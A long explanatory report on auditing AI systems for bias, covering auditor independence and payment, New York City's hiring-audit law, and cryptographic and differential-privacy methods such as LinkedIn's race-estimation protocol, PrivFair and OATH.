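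Developers have to hear about a problem before they can fix it, and outsiders often don't know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models generally has to report it to each company. The team built a form that can send one report to many recipients, but has not yet shown that this gets more flaws fixed.

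Sometimes the remedy is to stop using the system. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers after false matches. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting that false matches were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. The ban protected customers but did not require anyone to improve the software or its training data.

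A company can also adjust what its software shows without changing what the model has learned. LinkedIn's 2019 method reorders candidates after the model has scored them, so any bias in the scores or the training data remains.

In the first Gender Shades audit, all three companies' products misclassified women more often than men. The companies evidently did more to fix this than make their software label more faces as female. That alone would have reduced errors on women but increased errors on men, and in the re-audit errors fell for both. After the audit, Microsoft said it had modified its training data and testing practices. This is the most direct evidence that the audit led to better data, but outsiders could not inspect the data to check the company's claim.

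Auditors learn more when they can examine part of a product's design. Raji and colleagues looked at the lists of people that companies had used for celebrity-recognition software. White people made up 74% of Clarifai's list and 37% of Microsoft's, a difference that accuracy tests on 80 celebrities would not have revealed.

Collecting better data can also create new problems. IBM assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs uploaded to Flickr under open licences. Raji and colleagues note that neither the uploaders nor the people pictured had agreed to the photographs being used in face recognition.

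In Barcelona, even a perfect correction of the shortlisting process would have left out most people aged 55 and over. They make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but the data Galdón-Clavell received contained almost none of them. They may never have registered, staff or employers may have screened them out, or someone may have removed them while preparing the data. The agency would have to find out which of these happened before it could correct its records.

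## What makes an outside evaluator independent and diverse enough to trust?

The strongest evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from pollution control. Heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each factory normally chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

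### The Gujarat trial

The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings unannounced. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the worst quarter earned 35,000.

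Under the usual system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit for all pollutants.

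| System | According to auditors | According to repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 84.5% | 55.7% |
| Random assignment, central pay and checks | 66.9% | 61.5% |

The new system cut the gap from about 29 percentage points to 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

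Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated fall in average pollution also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that auditors became more truthful than that plants became much cleaner.

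It also can't show which change mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped, but no plant that year had the other changes without the bonus.

Random assignment and central payment could work much the same way for AI if there are enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Repeat measurements are harder to adapt because bias tests lack the standard unit and legal limit that a pollutant has. Two honest evaluators who chose different groups, test cases or error measures could reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring tool. A second evaluator would have to repeat the same test on the same version, so the developer would have to preserve that version. Paying evaluators for accuracy could do harm if the first evaluator and the checker used the same faulty method, because it would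 reward them for agreeing.

The plants also had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the trial. An AI developer might ignore an accurate report if nobody could penalise the developer.

### Who chooses and pays

Letting clients pick their auditors creates the same problem in other industries. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that car owners who can choose an emissions inspector tend to choose lenient ones. Test centres with more chances to sell owners other services are also more likely to pass cars that should fail. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

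That last finding seems to favour changing evaluators regularly, but the evidence on mandatory rotation is mixed. A new evaluator may notice errors that the previous one had come to accept. But it may need months to learn how a large platform stores its data, and by then its term may be nearly over.

Companies have shaped AI audits even without choosing a lenient auditor. Pymetrics, whose hiring algorithms were examined in the large study described earlier, helped frame the questions in a "cooperative audit" of its own software. HireVue, another hiring-software company, controlled the scope of the audit it commissioned. An auditor can answer the assigned questions truthfully and still miss bias that the client left out of the assignment.

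Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers of the most advanced models still largely decide who tests them, who pays and what becomes public. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators "employee-like" privileges inside their companies. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. The evidence on selling other services is relevant because a consultancy may hope to win further work from the companies it evaluates.

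New laws address only part of this. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual audits by financially independent auditors, but the audits will cover catastrophic risks, not ordinary bias. In September 2026, California created an official designation for evaluators but did not require developers to use designated evaluators.

### Access, publication and legal protection

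An evaluator with no ties to the developer may still lack the access needed to judge the system. Barocas and colleagues point out that some systems produce no outputs the public can see, so outsiders can't test them without the developer's help. Even when outsiders can find a disparity, they need the developer's records to trace it to data collection. Kalkar and colleagues note that developers seldom report data sources or labour practices in detail.

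Evaluators can also be misled if the company selects what they see. Raji and colleagues cite a researcher who studied factory monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, whose audits missed several major violations. The researcher partly blamed managers for screening the documents and interviews in advance. Advance notice can have a similar effect. In a study of 205 hospitals in England, patients reported cleaner hospitals during inspection periods.

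Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down their question, methods and required evidence before testing, and that a neutral authority settle disputes over access. If a company withholds something essential, the evaluator should be able to report "insufficient evidence". Otherwise, a company could avoid a bad result by withholding the data that would reveal it.

The right to publish matters because a client can withhold an accurate report. Raji and colleagues report that HireVue required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading its audit. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an oversight body receives the full report and the public receives a statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limitations. This would protect trade secrets, but a short statement probably wouldn't give other researchers enough detail to repeat the test.

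Uninvited evaluators also face legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and the German group AlgorithmWatch faced legal threats from Instagram. The face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups that had scrutinised it. A draft US federal law from June 2026 would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Researchers who audit a product without a licence, as many academics do, would apparently not be protected.

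### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual audits of hiring tools, shows how little an audit requirement can achieve when the audited company keeps most of the control. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Employers must report differences between groups in selection rates or scores, but the law doesn't limit those differences.

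In *Null Compliance* (2024), the study of 391 employers mentioned earlier, 155 student investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process.

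Withholding a bad audit can also cost an employer less than publishing it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suggested that lawyers might advise employers to risk the fine.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for reports for more than a year and found 44, covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's selection or scoring rate was below 80% of the comparison group's. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios exceeded 0.8, because that figure counted individual ratios. A typical report had about 30 of them, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across many audits.

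The reported ratios may also be wrong, because 83% of audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8, and another 50 applicants do not state their sex. If those 50 are all women, the women's rate could be as low as 40 / 150 = 27% if the tool rejected them all, or as high as 90 / 150 = 60% if it selected them all. The ratio would then be between 0.53 and 1.2.

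Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, under this kind of worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The figure dropped to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. This assumption is more realistic, but it could be wrong if people who expect discrimination are less likely to state their race.

Some audits contained almost no information about the tool. A few used made-up applicants with random scores. For tools that score candidates, the law requires comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. With random scores, about half of every group will be above it, so the ratios between groups will be close to 1 however the real tool behaves. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some results,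 so a job seeker couldn't tell how the tool worked at any one of them.

Enforcement has also been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection testified that it had not received a significant number of complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". But when the state comptroller's auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If most complaints never reach the department, a lack of them is poor evidence of compliance. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

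Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would not fix all of this. About 30% of the Gujarat plants failed to submit a report each year, and Duflo and colleagues found that the new system did not clearly change that share. New York would also need a clearer rule about which tools the law covers and someone other than the employer to check.

### Does a diverse group of evaluators find more?

An independent evaluator can still miss a bias by not testing for it. NIST is independent of the companies whose face-recognition software it tests, but Raji and colleagues note that its regular tests did not measure demographic differences until 2019. Conversely, Barocas and colleagues point out that one of the two Gender Shades researchers worked for a company whose product the study criticised.

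The theoretical case for diverse evaluators is good, because one person can be enough to discover a fault, as with the coded slur described earlier. Suppose a chatbot uses an insult that half of a language's speakers would recognise, but only 1% of other people would. A group of twenty evaluators who don't speak the language has an 18% chance of including someone who recognises the insult. Replacing three of them with speakers raises the chance to 89%.

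The evidence for this benefit is much weaker than the evidence on payment. In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), 21 people, who didn't need any expertise, examined search results in three workshops. The researchers recruited them through posters and mailing lists at one university. Participants identified many possible harms, but they didn't notice when the researchers had manipulated the results of the more convincing system, apparently because they had come to trust it. The study shows that ordinary users can raise useful concerns, but not that they find problems experts would miss, because the researchers didn't compare them with experts auditing the same searches.

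An evaluation can also include people from many countries without giving them control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. If the countries leading a test also decide what counts as harm and how to score it, local knowledge may affect the questions but not how the answers are judged.

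Adan and colleagues found that African teams that designed evaluations but didn't control the computers, funding and model access they needed were never more than partly independent. This follows partly from their definition, which requires evaluators to be able to continue without the approval of those who supply these resources. They also counted philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control, though a funder can decline to renew them. Still, they identify a practical weakness, since a team that can't rerun its test can't check whether a developer has fixed the problem.

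Red-teaming, in which people try to make a system produce harmful output, could provide better evidence about whether diverse teams find more faults. But if a Kenyan team and a British team each test a chatbot in their own language, the Kenyans might find more faults because the chatbot is worse in Kiswahili. It would be fairer to give mixed and uniform teams of the same size the same system, languages and time. A separate panel, including people from the affected communities, could then judge the reported faults without knowing which team found them.

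### Evaluators' own biases

Evaluators make many of the same choices as the developers they examine. They select test cases, write instructions, recruit judges and decide how to combine the judges' answers, and any of these choices can produce systematic error. They may also want a particular result, as when an evaluator hopes to please a client or a campaigning organisation hopes to find a scandal. If no real differences exist between groups, someone who makes 20 independent comparisons still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold.

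Publishing a plan before testing makes it harder to report only convenient comparisons, but it can't correct assumptions that all evaluators share. Kalkar and colleagues warn that many evaluators belong to the same social and professional circles as developers' staff and have similar ideas about which risks matter. All four researchers are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may benefit from a larger market for evaluators, but their concern is plausible.

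In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe safeguards at Forum AI, an evaluation organisation where they all work. Forum AI recruits experts with different viewpoints, tests their reasoning on practice cases and turns their judgements into written standards. An AI judge then applies these standards to new material. In a test on AI-written news, experts' agreement on whether answers were neutral had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, and the AI judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus.

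These figures show that the experts could apply the standards fairly consistently and that the AI could imitate them, but not that the standards are neutral. Forum AI chose the experts, and the practice cases may have screened out people who reason differently. If experts still disagree after a larger group has considered the case, the majority decides, so a minority can be overruled, as in data labelling. The AI judge would then repeat any shared bias in every evaluation.

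Forum AI publishes its standards but, like NIST, keeps its test material secret. The secrecy is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions favour one side. A second organisation with differently chosen experts could score a sample of the same answers under a confidentiality agreement. If the two panels' scores differed consistently on certain topics, at least one panel would be biased, though the comparison wouldn't show which.

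### What internal teams do better

Barocas and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, argue that a system's developers are better placed than outsiders to find some problems because they know how its parts fit together and what its intended uses are, and can test it before release. For example, a face recognition system must detect a face before it can recognise it. An outsider who tests recognition only on detected faces will miss any group whose faces the system fails to detect, while an engineer may know to test both steps.

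Companies that use a developer's model may also have the advantage of being close to users. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that this makes these companies well suited to testing for unfairness in a particular setting. A hospital, for instance, can see how doctors act on a model's advice, which the developer may never learn.

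Internal teams depend on their employer for access, pay and permission to publish. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed warnings from its own researchers about bias and misinformation. Developers also rarely publish evaluations, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company found no disparity or found one and didn't report it.

Internal teams are most useful for repairs, because they can trace an error to particular training examples, relabel them and retrain the model. An outside evaluator could then repeat the original test on the retrained model and select its own random sample of the changed labels to check.

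## How can bias be measured on data that no outsider may see?

To find out whether a system treats two groups differently, someone has to know which group each person belongs to and what the system decided about them. Often no single organisation has both pieces of information. For example, an employer knows whom its software rejected but may not know their ethnicity, while a research centre that has asked the applicants about their ethnicity may not know who was rejected. Neither can freely give its records to the other.

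For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost all said that getting demographic data was a significant barrier to testing for bias. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had gender and age, but few outside employment, health care and parts of finance had race. US law requires mortgage lenders to collect demographic data but almost entirely bars lenders from collecting it for other credit. European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity but makes an exception for some bias checks. Outside auditors often had to give advice without seeing any data. Some practitioners said that company lawyers feared creating evidence of discrimination that could be used in court.

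Outsiders can measure bias on data they may not see by using secure computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data.

### Adding numbers that nobody can read

One such method, secret sharing, splits a number into random-looking pieces. Suppose two organisations keep only the last digit of every sum. To hide a 1, an applicant's phone picks a random digit, say 7, and sends it to the first organisation. It sends 4 to the second, because 7 + 4 = 11, which ends in 1. The first organisation can't tell what the hidden number is, since it would be just as likely to receive a 7 if the applicant were hiding a 0.

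Each organisation can still add up its pieces. If three applicants hide 1, 0 and 1, the pieces might be 7 and 4, 2 and 8, and 9 and 2. The first organisation's pieces add up to 18, so it keeps the last digit, 8. The second's add up to 14, so it keeps 4. These add up to 12, and the last digit, 2, is the correct total.

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for hiring. A trusted third party takes an applicant's answer x and a random number r. It keeps one of the values x + r and x − r and gives the other to the employer. The average of the two is x. But the third party sees the original answer when it splits it, so applicants have to trust it not to keep a copy. Splitting the answer on the applicant's own device would avoid this.

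Additive homomorphic encryption lets someone add encrypted numbers without the key. In the widely used Paillier scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. Every number has many possible encryptions, so nobody can recognise a 1 by its encrypted form. With a toy key, for example, both 38 and 88 are encryptions of 1. Their product, 3,344, leaves a remainder of 194 when divided by 225, and the key holder can decrypt 194 as 2. Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long.

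Suppose an employer and a research centre want to compare interview rates for eight applicants:

| Applicant | Group (only the centre knows) | Interviewed (only the employer knows) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | A | 0 |
| 3 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 1 |
| 5 | B | 0 |
| 6 | B | 0 |
| 7 | B | 1 |
| 8 | B | 0 |

The employer encrypts the last column and sends it to the centre, which doesn't have the key. The centre adds the four encrypted values for group A and the four for group B, then returns the two encrypted totals. The employer decrypts them as 3 and 1. Each group has four people, so the interview rates are 75% and 25%. The employer doesn't learn anyone's group from the individual records, and the centre doesn't see anyone's result.

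### What a total can reveal

Encryption hides the inputs, but people can sometimes work them out from the answer. If the total for group A had been 4, anyone who knew the group's members could tell that all four got an interview. Comparing two totals can also expose one person. If the parties repeat the calculation without applicant 7, group B's total falls from 1 to 0, so applicant 7 must have got an interview. A minimum group size would make the first problem less likely but would not prevent the second.

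Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding randomness. A simple form, randomised response, changes some people's answers before anyone analyses them. With six racial categories, it keeps the true answer with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five categories, chosen at random. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value protects people more. When ε is about 1.61, e^ε is 5, so the method keeps the true answer half the time and records each other category 10% of the time. Any recorded answer is then at most five times as likely under one true category as under another.

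An analyst can correct for the false answers on average. If 20% of people belong to a group, the recorded share will be about 0.5 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 18%. The analyst subtracts 10 percentage points and divides by 0.4 to recover the 20%. *P2NIA* (2025), which applies differential privacy to audits, notes that this kind of estimate is unbiased under simple random sampling. But it is noisier, because dividing by 0.4 multiplies any sampling error by 2.5.

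| ε | True answer kept | Each false answer | Sampling error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 15.0% | 10.2 |
| 1.61 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 2.5 |
| 4.5 | 94.7% | 1.1% | 1.07 |

Even weak protection can badly distort the figures for a small group. Suppose 1% of people belong to a category. With ε at 4.5, about 2% of the recorded answers will name it, and slightly more than half of those will be false. Without a correction, a hiring rate calculated for the group would be based mostly on people outside it.

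### How much data a private audit needs

Random noise distorts estimates less if a trusted party adds it to the totals instead of to each person's answer. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health-care coverage, to see how restrictions on data affect estimates of group differences. According to a summary by He and colleagues, measures based on noisy totals were reliable at an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 people, and at about 0.05 with more than 5,000.

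These thresholds may be too optimistic for small minorities. A common method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 / ε to a count, which is roughly 3 people at an ε of 0.5 and 28 at 0.05. In a pool of 5,000, noise of 28 people changes the measured selection rate by about 1 percentage point for a group of 2,500, but by nearly 6 points for a group of 500.

The thresholds also don't apply to randomised response. With six categories and an ε of 0.05, randomised response would record the true answer 17.4% of the time and each false answer 16.5% of the time, so the data would contain almost no information. *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (2022) proposes adding randomness to each person's data, but for federated learning, in which many people's devices jointly train a model. Its method relies on the very large number of participants in such systems.

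Zaccour and colleagues found that cutting down or anonymising individual records before giving them to auditors could greatly increase errors in the audit. They also warn that synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, may lose unusual cases, which are more likely to come from minorities. A company could therefore claim to be transparent while providing poor data that make a real disparity harder to find.

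### How LinkedIn estimates race

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that LinkedIn uses to measure how its AI treats racial groups in the US. Only about 6% of US members have stated their race in LinkedIn's voluntary survey. LinkedIn tried correcting statistically for who had answered, which gave the right direction of bias but did not reliably give its size.

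The company therefore estimates members' race from their surnames and postal areas, using 2010 census tables and a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For each race, the method multiplies the share of people with the surname who belong to that race by the share of that race's population who live in the area, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose 60% of people with a surname are White, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. Suppose also that an area contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's White people, 5 in 10,000 of its Black people and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives a ratio of 0.6 to 1.5 to 0.1, so a person with that surname in that area has a 27% chance of being White, 68% of being Black and 5% of being in another group. The calculation assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same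 race, which Osoba and colleagues say is probably untrue.

LinkedIn never assigns a member to a single race. The person in the example would count as 0.68 of a person in the average for Black members and 0.27 in the average for White members. Members can also opt out, according to an earlier account of the design, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024).

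### How the two teams combine their data

LinkedIn's responsible-AI team prepares the race estimates, and a product team holds the results of the system under test. They match their records as follows:

1. The responsible-AI team encrypts its member numbers and race estimates, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
2. The product team adds its own layer of encryption to the member numbers, shuffles the rows and returns them.
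3. The product team sends its own table, with encrypted member numbers and results.
4. The responsible-AI team adds its layer to those member numbers. The doubly encrypted numbers match whichever layer went on first, much as (x³)⁵ equals (x⁵)³.
5. The responsible-AI team joins the tables and deletes the member numbers. It then decrypts the race estimates and uses them to compute weighted totals of the results, which stay encrypted.
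6. The product team decrypts the totals.

This kind of encryption lets the teams add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known numbers, but not compare or divide them. The product team therefore does any sorting and comparing before it encrypts its data, and divides the totals after decrypting them.

To hide the totals, the responsible-AI team multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same random number. In the hiring example, 3/4 might become 51/68. This is weak protection, because the product team can cancel the common factor to get back to 3/4. With larger totals, the product team would often recover the exact numbers too, though these would describe a whole group, not one member.

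The system also applies randomised response to the races that members stated, with ε at 4.5, which changes about 5.3% of them. It lowers any probability above 0.825 by a small random amount. Otherwise, someone could tell from the certainty of a record that the member had stated their race. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that an ε of 4.5 is weak protection on its own, and rely mainly on encryption, deletion and internal rules.

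### What LinkedIn checked and found

Osoba and colleagues tested the encrypted calculation on artificial data for 40,000 searches, with correct answers set in advance. The system's answers were within 0.0003 of the correct ones. In one case, it returned 0.3397 instead of 0.3400. This is good evidence that encryption did not distort the arithmetic. The test could not show whether the race estimates are accurate, because it used random race probabilities unrelated to the results.

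The team then measured two live systems. One ranked members, and the test compared people in adjacent places by how relevant they later proved. If the lower-placed person was consistently more relevant when the two belonged to different groups, the ranking had probably favoured the higher-placed person's group. The test found no statistically significant sign of this in the top six places. But it combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group, so it could have missed a problem affecting only one of them. If relevance depended on how other users responded to those members, prejudice among those users could also make a biased ranking look correct.

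The other system recommended items to members. The test compared the quality of its recommendations across six racial categories and again found no significant difference. LinkedIn classified both systems as having low bias.

LinkedIn's rule for detecting a disparity is lenient, because it counts a difference between groups only if their confidence intervals, the ranges of values compatible with the data, don't overlap. Two equally precise estimates differ significantly at the usual 5% level once they are about 2.8 standard errors apart, but their 95% intervals overlap until they are 3.9 standard errors apart. The published results don't include the groups' scores, so readers can't apply a stricter test.

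Uncertain race estimates can also hide a disparity. Suppose half of the members have names and addresses that make them 80% likely to belong to group A, and the rest are 80% likely to belong to group B. If a system selects 50% of A and 30% of B, it will select 46% of the first half and 34% of the second. The weighted estimates are then

A: 0.8 × 46% + 0.2 × 34% = 43.6%

B: 0.2 × 46% + 0.8 × 34% = 36.4%

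The measured gap is 7.2 percentage points instead of 20, even though every probability is correct. The estimates would be accurate if the system responded only to what names and addresses reveal, such as the neighbourhood, but not if it treated neighbours with the same surname differently by race. Osoba and colleagues recognise that vague estimates can shrink measured disparities towards zero, but their confidence intervals don't include this error, so the finding of "low bias" is weaker than it sounds.

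### Whom the measurements leave out

The survey answers can't establish how accurate the race estimates are. LinkedIn found the estimates informative but imperfect, and could check them only against the 6% who had stated their race. Those members appear to be unrepresentative. In a separate analysis of the survey respondents, about 34.6% of White members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles, compared with the new system's estimates of 23.3% and 21.9% for US members.

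The system also excludes everyone outside the US, because the census tables don't apply to them. It excludes residents of some US states because of local privacy laws. In the test of recommendations, every racial group's quality score was less than 80% of the score for the full test dataset. Osoba and colleagues think the exclusions are the most likely reason. The comparison between groups could still be valid for the members included, but it may not hold for those excluded.

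Both teams in the calculation work for LinkedIn. The protocol can stop a curious employee from looking up a member's estimated race, but it offers less protection if managers order the teams to pool their data. Outsiders also can't check whether the teams entered the right data, since the encrypted calculation runs correctly on whatever they enter. Airbnb and Meta have related programmes that use outside bodies for part of the work.

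Even inside one company, testing and debugging the system cost at least ten times as much as for comparable software run by a single team, because many faults appeared only when the two sides exchanged data.

### Auditing a secret model

An outside investigator may have sensitive records of people, while a company has a model it won't reveal. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) presents a software library that lets the investigator test the model for bias while keeping the records private from the company and the model private from the investigator.

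In one version, both sides split each of their numbers into three pieces and share them among three servers. A 5 might become 7, 2 and 6, whose sum, 15, ends in 5. The first server receives 7 and 2, the second receives 2 and 6, and the third receives 6 and 7. No server can work out the number alone, but any two could do so together, so this version assumes that no more than one is dishonest. The servers run the model on the hidden records and send their pieces of the results to the investigator, who combines them into selection rates or error rates for each group.

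The time this takes depends on the size of the model and on how much the parties trust one another. Assessing 200 applicants with a 47-parameter loan model took between 1.4 seconds and 4 minutes. Assessing 56 pictures with an image model of 1.48 million parameters took 30 seconds when three servers followed the rules, and almost 12 hours when two parties worked without outside servers and guarded against each other's cheating. Nearly all of the 12 hours was spent producing the predictions, while comparing the groups took about 4 minutes. Because the time grows in proportion to the number of pictures, 1,000 pictures would take about nine days in the two-party setup.

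PrivFair can't stop a company from submitting a fairer model than the one its customers use. Cryptographic certificates of fairness address this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a three-stage certificate. First, the company locks in its model, so that any later change would be noticed, and proves that the gap between groups on a chosen dataset is below a public limit. As the company then serves its customers, each one sends the auditor a coded fingerprint of their data and the decision they received. Finally, the company proves that the gap was also below the limit for those customers, and the auditor checks a random sample of decisions to confirm that they came from the locked model.

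The number of checks needn't grow with the number of customers. If the company used another model for 1% of decisions, a random sample of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one of those decisions. Sampling also makes the certificate much faster than checking every decision as the company makes it. FairProof, an earlier system with a different definition of fairness, took almost four minutes per decision for a network with 130 parameters. OATH added less than a quarter of a second while the customer waited, and its later audit took under 10 seconds per decision for a model with 42.5 million parameters.

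| System | What it hides | Who gets the result | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's system | Race estimates from the product team, and individual results from the responsible-AI team | Teams at LinkedIn | The two teams will not pool their data |
| PrivFair | The model from the investigator, the records from the company, and both from any servers | The investigator | The company submits the model it really uses |
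| OATH | The model and training data from the auditor and customers, and customers' data from the auditor | The auditor learns that the gap is below the limit | Customers give true information, and nobody colludes |

OATH requires the company to know each customer's group because the method sets a separate cut-off score for each group. Andrus and colleagues note that it is an open question whether anti-discrimination law allows companies to use demographic traits in decisions, so a company might get its certificate by doing something unlawful. The auditor also learns little about the size of the disparity. If the limit is 5 percentage points, a company with a gap of 4.9 points gets the same certificate as one with no gap.

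### Who agrees to take part

When these methods rely on people stating their group, the results depend on who is willing to do so. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing data to check hiring software for bias, and analysed 795 responses. Participants rated features of a data-sharing scheme from least to most acceptable. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 76 doesn't mean that 76% of people would share their data.

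| Feature | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| Anonymised and encrypted data | 76.2 |
| The same, with the data split between organisations | 86.5 |
| No payment | 40.3 |
| $1 gift card | 58.9 |
| $5 gift card | 79.9 |
| Data stored by a research centre | 76.9 |
| Data stored by a specialised company | 56.7 |
| Auditors or regulators collect the data | 73.6 |
| Companies that develop hiring systems collect the data | 63.5 |

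Splitting the data made the scheme more acceptable, but payment had the largest effect on people's choices between complete schemes, even though they put it last when ranking seven features directly. They also preferred schemes that collected qualifications and hiring decisions as well as demographic details, possibly because they thought the extra data would do more good.

The scores may overstate how many people would take part in practice. The participants were paid survey-takers from Prolific who had already told the researchers their ethnicity and had to pass a short test on how the scheme worked. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members stated their race, which suggests that a real request could get a much weaker response, although LinkedIn asked a different population for a different reason.

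Offering a $5 gift card rather than no payment raised acceptance by 42 points among people under 45 but by 27 points among older people, so paying participants could make a sample younger. Non-White participants were more willing than White participants to accept anonymisation and encryption without splitting the data (80.2 compared with 73.6).

As in other voluntary surveys, uneven participation biases the comparison only if the people who take part have had different results from those who don't.

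Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for jobs, and the employer interviews 30% of group A and 20% of group B. In group A, half of those interviewed and half of those rejected share their data. In group B, 60% of those interviewed share theirs, but only 30% of those rejected do, perhaps because they no longer trust the employer. The audit then receives data from 120 interviewed and 240 rejected people in group B, so the group's measured interview rate is 33%, and it appears to do better than group A. If group B's two sharing percentages were swapped, its measured rate would be 11%, which greatly exaggerates the disparity. In both cases, the encrypted totals would be exactly right for the people who shared their data.

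The employer could notice that something was wrong, because it knows that the interview rate for all 2,000 applicants is 25%. The rate would be 31% among the first set of participants and 20% among the second. But the employer couldn't tell from this which group's figures were distorted, because it doesn't know which groups the people who declined belong to.

In the scheme that He and colleagues describe, applicants are asked for data after the hiring process ends, when they know the result. Asking before the employer decides would prevent the result from affecting who takes part, although people who expected discrimination might still refuse. But applicants might then feel that refusing would hurt their chances, and the researchers cite arguments that consent in hiring may never be truly free. A research centre could reduce that pressure by collecting the answers itself and matching them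 to the employer's records in encrypted form, so that the employer never learns who declined.

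## Has controlled data sharing made any model less biased?

Airbnb and Meta provide the best evidence that protected data can help reduce a disparity. Both companies estimated people's race without attaching it to their accounts, changed how their platforms worked, and later reported smaller gaps between groups. Neither has shown that its underlying models became less biased. Airbnb mostly changed its booking rules, and Meta adjusts the results after its models make their predictions.

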